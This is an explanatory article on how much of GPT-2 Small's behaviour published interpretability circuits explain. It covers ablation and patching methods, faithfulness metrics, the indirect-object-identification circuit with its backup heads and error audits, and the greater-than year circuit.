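# How much of GPT-2 Small's behaviour known circuits explain

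## GPT-2 Small, circuits, and what it means to explain a share of behaviour

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces longer text by running repeatedly and adding one token each time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a trained network's internal parts to try to work out what it computes, have done more of their circuit work on this model than on any other. They have published accounts of how it chooses a name to finish a sentence, completes a range of years and continues a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. Many of these accounts report the percentage of the behaviour that a certain set of parts recovers. The meaning of that percentage depends on which two quantities the researchers divided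 to get it.

### The model and its parts

The default settings in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* give GPT-2 a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input length of 1,024 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each position carries through the network and that 12 layers update in turn. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The model therefore has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a programming tutorial, gives each MLP layer 3,072 neurons, which makes 36,864 in total. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector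 at each position by an unembedding matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream and overwrites nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the passage through one layer as follows, leaving out the rescaling step called layer normalisation:

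h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after that layer's attention heads have added their outputs but before its MLP layer has. Expanded over all twelve layers, the equation gives the final vector as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP layer. Circuit research depends on this because researchers can remove a term from the sum and see how the logits change.

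The residual stream does no processing itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it. The channel is crowded, since a single MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. One path through the stream skips all twelve layers and goes directly from a token's embedding to the unembedding. A model using only this path can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

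The online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives the model's exact size as 124,439,808 parameters, which divide up like this:

| Part | Parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 38.6 million | 31% |
| Position embeddings | 0.8 million | 0.6% |
| Attention layers | 28.3 million | 23% |
| MLP layers | 56.7 million | 46% |
| Layer normalisation | under 0.04 million | under 0.1% |

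The unembedding adds no parameters to the total because it reuses the token embeddings. Published totals for the model vary. OpenAI first listed it at 117 million, and TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability work, describes it as an 80-million-parameter model, close to the 85 million in the attention and MLP layers alone.

The MLP layers hold twice as many parameters as the attention layers, but most circuits traced by hand describe attention heads. Elhage and colleagues explained that they had had much less success understanding MLP layers, and most of their paper deals with toy models that have none. Parameter count does not measure influence on the output, but an account that covers only heads leaves the larger set of parameters undescribed.

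Researchers study GPT-2 Small because its weights are public, it runs on an ordinary computer, and it is a working language model trained on real web pages. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, compared detailed study of one task in one model to the use of model organisms in biology. As work on the model accumulated, researchers had more reason to choose it. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, lists six releases of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few recognisable features) for GPT-2 Small between December 2023 and July 2024. Researchers can also test new circuit-finding methods against the circuits already found in this model. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, did so with a search program trained by reinforcement learning, and six of the seven behaviours he held back for testing had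 published circuits in GPT-2 Small. However, results may not carry over to other models. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, they found heads that directly affected the same task but did not fit the roles they had described in the small model.

### Where to look and what to copy

An attention head uses separate matrices to compute how much weight to give each earlier token and what information to bring over from those tokens. For example, a head does both at the final "to" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent reader finishes with "Mary".

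The QK matrix, for query and key, governs where to look. The head compares the stream at the current position (the query) with the stream at each available position (the keys), and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one. The OV matrix, for output and value, governs what to copy: it transforms the stream at each attended position into a vector that the head adds at the current one. If x_j is the stream at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, then the head writes

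Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable. A head could look at "Mary" and write something that raises the logit for "Mary", or look at the same place and write something that lowers it. A description of a head therefore needs both halves, and a picture of its attention weights gives only one.

Heads also affect each other. An early head's output to the residual stream can change a later head's queries or keys, and therefore which positions it attends to, or it can change the values the later head copies. An explanation therefore has to describe these interactions as well as each head's role.

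### Circuits, ablation and patching

Khadka treats GPT-2 Small as a graph with 158 nodes: the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the input and the logits. Every component can take input from any earlier one, and each head has separate inputs for query, key and value, so about 32,000 edges connect the nodes. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and edges, that a researcher claims is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Wang and colleagues counted a head at one token position as a node, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses single neurons. Researchers also choose which behaviour to study. According to Barez and colleagues, work of this kind defines a capability by a dataset of prompts, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

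Researchers test a circuit by running it without the rest of the model. Later layers still take input from the removed parts, so researchers have to supply a substitute for that input, and three are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which is simple but drastic. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones. They also found the results noisy.

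Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If a head always outputs a name, its average still shows that the output is a name, but not which one. The choice of reference set therefore matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the task sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is most of what the model needs to find the answer.

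Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) prefers this method, arguing that replacing the output with zeros or averages pushes the model into states that no real text would produce.

Resample ablation is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and save the model's activations on the Louvre prompt. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about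 a landmark's location, so components that respond only to these shared features produce the same output in both runs, and patching them changes nothing.

The direction of copying affects what one finds. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean one (noising) shows which components the behaviour needs, while copying from clean into corrupted (denoising) shows which are enough to restore it. If the answer depends on A and B together, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising one component at a time misses both, because restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough by itself, noising A has no visible effect because B still produces the answer, and a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda add that any result found this way supports claims only about the model's behaviour on the prompts used.

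### Three formulas

Most studies of single tasks begin with the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(right answer) − logit(chosen wrong answer)

For the sentence about the drink, the logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in the full model, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The subtraction cancels whatever raises both names equally, such as the general expectation that a name comes next. This helps isolate a mechanism, but it also means the metric doesn't measure how the model arrived at that expectation. Other metrics can give different results. In patching experiments on the much larger GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important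 when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Faithfulness turns the metric into a proportion. Write m(M) for the full model's average score on the task, m(C) for the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) for the score when everything is. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A circuit that does no better than the ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1. Wang and colleagues instead report the plain gap between m(M) and m(C). Khadka uses 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL measures how far the circuit's whole next-token distribution is from the model's, and KL_cut is the same distance with every edge cut. This measure is stricter in one respect, because a circuit can match the model's relative scores for two names exactly and still differ from it on the other 50,255 tokens.

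Faithfulness also doesn't behave quite like a share, because it can exceed 100%. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports circuits in GPT-2 Small that outperform the full model on their task. Some attention heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out scores higher even though it describes the model's behaviour less accurately.

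For ordinary text there is usually no single right answer to set against a wrong one, and researchers turn to the loss, the model's average surprise at the token that actually came next. They replace some part of the model with an interpretable substitute and compute

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with substitute) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

The share of loss a substitute recovers depends heavily on the ablated loss. In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 3.0 nats and the model with the substitute has a loss of 3.3. If ablating the part raises the loss to 10, the substitute has recovered 6.7 of 7.0 nats, or about 96%. If a gentler ablation raises the loss only to 4, the same substitute has recovered 0.7 of 1.0, or 70%. In both cases, the substitute lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the true next token from about 5.0% to 3.7%. A loss of 10 is close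 to blind guessing, since a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would score 10.8. The more damage an ablation does, the better any substitute scores. Faithfulness has the same weakness, because m(∅) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and published circuits do score differently under different ablations.

### Explained, but of what?

"Explained" can refer to three different things. The first is how much of the model's performance on a single task a circuit preserves. The second is how much of a single component's effect a description captures. For example, a researcher who proposes that a certain head copies names can replace it with something that does only that, then check how much of the damage from removing the head this repairs. The third is how much of the model's prediction of all text anyone can account for, with each kind of problem appearing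 as often as it does in ordinary text.

A component score can be high even when the component has little effect on the loss. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss on ordinary text from 3.000 to 3.020 nats, and that substituting a hand-written imitation of the head lowers it to 3.005. The imitation has captured 75% of the head's effect, but that effect is only 0.02 nats.

The problem with a task score is how much the test holds fixed. When Wang and colleagues ran their circuit alone, they left all twelve MLP layers in operation and averaged the ablated heads' outputs separately for each sentence template, so the grammar of the sentence stayed available to the circuit. These decisions are sensible for studying how the model chooses between two names, but they mean the test didn't cover recognising English, parsing the clause or predicting that a name was due. Even on these prompts, the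 logit difference doesn't capture the whole prediction. The full model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half its probability went to other tokens. A circuit could match the model's logit difference perfectly without explaining the model's choice among those tokens.

Sentences of this form are rare in ordinary text. Covering more tasks would help, but adding their scores would not give a figure for all text, because one head can belong to several circuits and no one has a list of the tasks that make up ordinary text.

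## Completing a sentence with the right name: the indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

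The prompts combine 15 templates with 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token, so words fall at the same positions in all sentences made from one template. On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. Both figures compare only the two names. Among all possible next tokens, the right name had an average probability of 49%.

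A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements this procedure. The procedure does not use information about who is giving and who is receiving, and it works only because the giver's name is the repeated one.

### The route from "John" to "Mary"

The table lists the 26 heads. Each belongs to the circuit only at the position shown, where it writes its output.

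| Group | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
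| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

The model first has to detect that "John" has occurred before, and it does this in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position. Induction heads get the same result indirectly. A previous-token head has already stored at "went" the information that the preceding word was "John", and an induction head at the second "John" matches that information and attends to "went". In repeated text, induction heads use this match to predict the next word, but here the circuit uses it to locate the first "John".

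The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) then carry this information from the second "John" to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. Their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". They attend to "Mary" instead and copy it into the output. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

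The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues prefer to count pairs of a head and a token position, which puts the circuit at 1.1% of the model. A 16-token prompt has 2,304 such pairs, roughly the total their percentage implies. Counting pairs describes more exactly what the test leaves running, but it also makes the circuit look smaller because most words in the sentence, such as "store" and "drink", have no role in it. Neither count includes the MLP layers.

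The count of 26 heads is also not exact. The abstract in the conference listing for Wang and colleagues' paper gives 28, and the backup group in the final version contains whichever heads passed a threshold that they describe as arbitrary. The logic of the task requires far fewer heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a stripped-down version in which the model receives three names in a row, one of them repeated, and has to give the other. One layer with two heads solves this version perfectly, according to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). GPT-2 Small has to do the same thing inside English sentences, with heads that it also uses for other text.

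### Tracing the heads back from the output

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits, at each step looking for the heads that fed directly into the part they had just identified. Ordinary activation patching can't separate direct influence from indirect. If replacing head 9.9's output changes the logits, the change may have come through a later head that reads from 9.9. They therefore devised a variant, path patching, that isolates the direct effect of one sender on one receiver at a time.

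Each original prompt has a partner with the same wording and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name in the partner occurs twice, so it has no clear right answer. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the three-name prompt and hold every other head at its saved original output. The MLP layers compute as usual.
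3. Record what the receiver computes from its altered input.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with that recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

Fixing the other heads' outputs in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. It doesn't block routes through MLP layers, so a "direct" effect in this paper can include unexamined processing by those layers. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

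With the logits as receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the name appeared 98% of the time for the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, compared with 12% for an average head.

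Wang and colleagues next asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". They set aside the heads' values, because the heads seemed simply to copy, and their keys, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its position probably holds little information about the task. They then patched the queries, and four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

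These S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid (a token signal) or which position to avoid (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered prompts and inserted them into runs on the originals. Swapping the first two names, for example, gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence has moved, so only the position signal is wrong. Replacing both names with random ones while keeping the pattern has the opposite effect: the position signal is right and the token signal carries no useful information. The resulting logit differences were:

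| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum of two terms fits these numbers quite well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

Each S is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and S_tok is 0 for random names. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself, and with both signals inverted the model predicts "John" over "Mary" about as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John". The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding words at the start of the sentence left the logit difference at 3.57.

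The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so they must get the first one's position from other heads. Path patching into their values found four such heads. The duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John", and the induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after it. Giving these four heads a false position signal hurt performance at least 88% as much as giving one to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position hurt it less than 8% as much. A last round of path patching, into the induction heads' keys at "went", found the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

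Some of these heads also behave as labelled outside the task. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any others in the model, 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. The third duplicate-token head, 0.10, showed no such pattern. There is less evidence about how the early heads work. Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time to check in the weights whether the duplicate-token heads detect matches and copy positions, and they did not investigate how an induction head produces a pointer.

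### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues identified three name movers as the main source of the right answer, then removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the three heads removed and found that others had taken over. Heads that had contributed slightly now contributed a lot, and the negative name movers pushed less hard against "Mary", with one of them, 10.7, now pushing in favour of it. From the heads that now helped, they picked the eight that had an effect above 2% and were not already in another group, and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second.

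Wang and colleagues suggest that the takeover comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not test this, and they say it is also unclear how the takeover works. Other researchers have since studied such compensation on ordinary text and call it self-repair. Because of this compensation, someone who started by ablating the name movers would have concluded that they hardly matter, although they produce most of the preference for "Mary" in the intact model.

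### Three tests of the circuit

A list of heads with plausible roles may still be wrong or incomplete, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. F(X) is the average logit difference when only the part X of the model runs normally and every head outside X is set to its average output on the three-name prompts. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with the heads in K removed.

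Faithfulness here is the gap between the logit differences of the model and the circuit, |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. However, an appendix table in the same paper implies that the intact circuit scores 2.62, which would be 74%. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the 26 heads using normalised faithfulness and got 96% with mean ablation and 64% with resample ablation.

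The second test, completeness, deals with the problem that the backup heads exposed. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score and still have missed half of what is there. The omission comes to light when the researcher removes the known mechanism from both circuit and model, because the circuit then fails and the model doesn't. Completeness therefore requires that

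|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

stay small for every set K of heads in the circuit. With 26 heads there are 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tried a sample. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did removing a whole group such as the name movers. They then built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and reached gaps of up to 3.09.

A gap of 3.09 is 87% of the model's logit difference, which matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence. After these removals, the circuit and the model perform very differently on this task. Since the same MLP layers run in both, the difference can only come from heads outside the circuit, or from the circuit's heads at other positions. These heads are hard to identify because the removed sets mix heads from different groups. One set, for example, consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token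 head. Wang and colleagues conclude that their circuit fails the most challenging tests, and they leave these sets for later work.

The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no idle parts. For every head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K is necessary because a backup head makes little difference until the heads it stands in for are removed. For example, the circuit scores 0.24 without any of the S-inhibition heads. Restoring 8.10 alone raises the score to 1.01, while restoring 7.3 alone raises it only to 0.43. Every head passed, though Wang and colleagues set the threshold at only 1% of the model's logit difference. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed, moving the score from 0.41 to 0.45.

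For comparison, they also tested a cruder circuit made up of the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and no negative or backup name movers. Yet it did better on the faithfulness test, with a gap to the model of 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit.

The cruder circuit probably scores close to the model because its omissions cancel out. Taking the two negative name movers out of the full circuit raises its score to 4.07, above the model's 3.56, and taking out the other eleven heads lowers it again to about the right level. The completeness test can distinguish a circuit that does what the model does from one whose errors happen to balance, which a single average can't. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the model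 kept much more of its performance than the cruder circuit did. However, their greedy search found removals that left large gaps between the model and both circuits, so the full circuit is better only on the easier removals.

### What the circuit leaves out

The largest omission is the MLP layers, all twelve of which ran normally in every test. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only these move information between positions, which the task requires. Knocking out most MLP layers individually made little difference, but without the first, the model preferred the wrong name. It also preferred the wrong name when they knocked out every MLP layer except the first, with a logit difference of −1.1. The MLP layers are therefore essential to the behaviour, but the account doesn't describe what they do.

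Wang and colleagues also say they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", though they can show what information the heads read there. Using path patching, they found a few earlier heads that influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, including 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, but none with a significant direct effect on their queries.

The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating that name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, which would not confuse a human reader. In GPT-2 Small, it cut the logit difference to 1.23 and raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence said that John had the good day, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so adding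 a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

This result supports the procedure, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. On the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the original sentences. A model that relied only on finding an unrepeated name would have no basis for choosing, because both names are repeated. GPT-2 Small still ranks the right name higher on more than three-quarters of these prompts, so something other than the three-step procedure must be contributing.

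### The prompts the model gets wrong

GPT-2 Small also makes mistakes on unaltered prompts. In the summer of 2024, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on every sentence that the original templates and word lists can produce with the giver named first, about 9 million, and reported the results in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*. The model preferred the wrong name on 1.348% of them. Many of the failures involved particular names. When Lisa gave something to Katie, for example, the average logit difference was 0.02, nearly a tie. GPT-2 Medium failed on 0.044% of the same sentences and GPT-2 Large on 0.064%.

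Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report a much higher error rate in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, where GPT-2 Small gets only 79.7% of IOI prompts right. They write that this lies within the range Wang and colleagues reported, but the earlier paper gives no such range. The results differ mainly because the 99.3% counts a success whenever the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write and counted a success only if its first word was the right name, so "the" or "his" also counted as a failure. The model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so other words will quite often come first.

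Accuracy also depends on the prompts. The audit used 300 prompts with eight possible gifts, and one gift, "the keys", accounted for most of the failures. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys". It failed on only 19 of the other 255, an accuracy of 92.5%. Across five sets of prompts made with different random seeds, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%. The model likely fails on these prompts because "the keys to the" is a common phrase, so after "gave the keys to" it may predict a car or a house rather than a person. Such an answer is scored the same as a wrong name.

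In their audit, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for signs of failure inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 8, to find features that were more active on failed prompts. Neuronpedia labels the strongest of these as relating to cryptographic keys. Its average activation was 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes, which suggested a simple explanation, that the wrong sense of "keys" disrupts the circuit.

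Their own checks didn't support the idea that the feature causes the failures. If it did, removing it should have restored the right answers, but accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simple classifier could predict failures just as well from the raw residual stream as from the hundred best features. With other random seeds, other features ranked highest. The feature seems to respond to the word "keys" but not to cause the failures, or at least not alone. The audit shows that the choice of object strongly affects what the model writes, but it doesn't explain how.

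Zhang and colleagues tested whether the published circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. They went back to comparing only the two names, and on that measure GPT-2 Small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. With mean ablation, the circuit's 26 heads gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit chose the right name. These disagreements barely affect an average over all prompts because the model makes so few errors. A rule that always picked the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts without explaining any of its mistakes.

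They then searched for heads that would bring the errors back. They considered 3,574 ways of adding a head at a position and chose 63. On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on the prompts the model got right fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced 41% of the errors at best, and a simple bias towards the repeated name, set to lose the same number of right answers, reproduced only 20%. The missing errors therefore depend on particular heads that the original account omits, and the additions outnumber the original circuit's heads by more than two to one.

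Most of the recovered errors pass through heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. The added heads bring in information about the object, such as whether it is a bone or a snack, which the three-step procedure ignores. This information alters how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. Inserting only this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. Zhang and colleagues also left the prompt unchanged but gave the added heads the information they would have picked up if the object had been a "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors, and holding the S-inhibition heads to their old outputs undid 68 of those corrections.

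A second source of errors is the recipient's own name. Five heads in the first layer and later MLP layers change the keys the name movers use to find it, so the name movers retrieve it less strongly and a negative name mover retrieves it more strongly. Restoring these keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside in 2022 because they assumed that a name so early in the sentence would carry little information about the task.

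## Greater-than and other circuits traced on fixed prompts

The circuit for names covers only attention heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a behaviour that depends mainly on MLP layers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small correctly assigns most of its probability to two-digit endings above 32, since a war can't end before it starts.

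### Choosing a later year

Hanna and colleagues generated sentences from this template with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "siege" and "voyage", and start years between 1102 and 1798. They left out every year that GPT-2 reads as a single token, because the model never has to complete such a year in two steps. These are the more frequent years, including those of the 20th century.

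Many answers are right, so a logit difference between two tokens would not do. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and p_y for the probability of the two-digit ending y, the main metric is

probability difference = Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

The difference in probability between valid and invalid years can run from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. If the model put all its probability on two-digit endings, that score would mean about 91% on valid years and 9% on invalid ones. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without looking at the start year, so Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharply the probabilities jump at the boundary, as p_{YY+1} − p_{YY−1}. This averaged 6.0%. Neither metric captures the drop in the model's probabilities 15 to 20 years after the start, which probably occurs because wars and voyages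 in its training text seldom lasted longer.

To find the circuit, they used path patching. Each sentence had a partner with the start year's last two digits changed to 01. A component that reads the partner will favour every year after 01, including 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original sentence. If feeding a component the partner's input along one path lowers the probability difference, that path carries information about the start year. The route they found runs as follows, with layers numbered from 0 to 11:

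1. At "32", MLP layers 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) process the number.
2. At the final "17", heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 attend to "32" and copy it there.
3. MLP 8 reads what the heads have copied and works mainly through the MLP layers after it.
4. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above 32, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years.

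The evidence for these roles comes largely from the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens it scores highest. The heads' outputs score "32" above every other token in the vocabulary. Since "32" would be a wrong answer, the comparison has to happen after the heads. Patching confirmed that the MLP layers have different roles. Giving the logits the wrong version of MLP 10's output lowered performance by 56%, and giving it to the later MLP layer lowered performance by 16%. For MLP 8, the drop was 14% through the direct path and 39% through the indirect paths.

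For the main test of the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the 01 sentences to the whole model except along the paths from the seven heads through MLPs 8 to 11. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's score (the rounded figures give 89.0%). This is a plain ratio, with no fully ablated score subtracted. If two-digit endings again took all the probability, the share on invalid years would rise by about half, from about 9% to about 14%. The boundary became slightly sharper than in the full model, at 8%. In the reverse test, the circuit's parts received the 01 sentences and everything else received the originals. The score fell to −36.6%, so the rest of the model can't do the task alone.

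Adding the early components from step 1 and restricting the seven heads' inputs to them hardly changed the result, which was 71.5%. The heads' queries still came from the intact model in that test, so the circuit shows what the heads read from "32" but explains little about how they come to attend to it.

### What the neurons contribute

Hanna and colleagues also patched each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons separately and found that most made almost no difference. None of the most important neurons they examined compares two numbers. A single neuron couldn't do so, because it always adds the same pattern of logits, only stronger or weaker, and the right pattern changes with the start year. One of the ten most important neurons, for example, always favours late years. Adding the outputs of the top ten produces a rough version of greater-than, and adding those of the top 100 or 200 produces a sharper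 one.

It is less clear how the neurons come to fire in the right combination. The vectors entering these MLP layers are arranged in order of start year, which the comparison might use, but performance barely changed when Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions that carry this ordering. When they erased the start year from the heads' output so that no linear readout could recover it, the probability difference fell only to 64.7%. They say they have no conclusive answer to how the MLP layers compute the comparison.

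### Prompts that use the circuit, rightly and wrongly

A circuit found with one template may be specific to that template. Hanna and colleagues tried others and checked how much of the model's performance the same circuit recovers:

| Prompt | What GPT-2 Small predicts | Recovered by the year circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later years | 98.8% |
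| A luxury good's price range in dollars, from 17YY to 17 | Higher prices | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger numbers | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself, wrongly | Model uses other parts |
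| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | Often one above the last number, wrongly | Model uses other parts |

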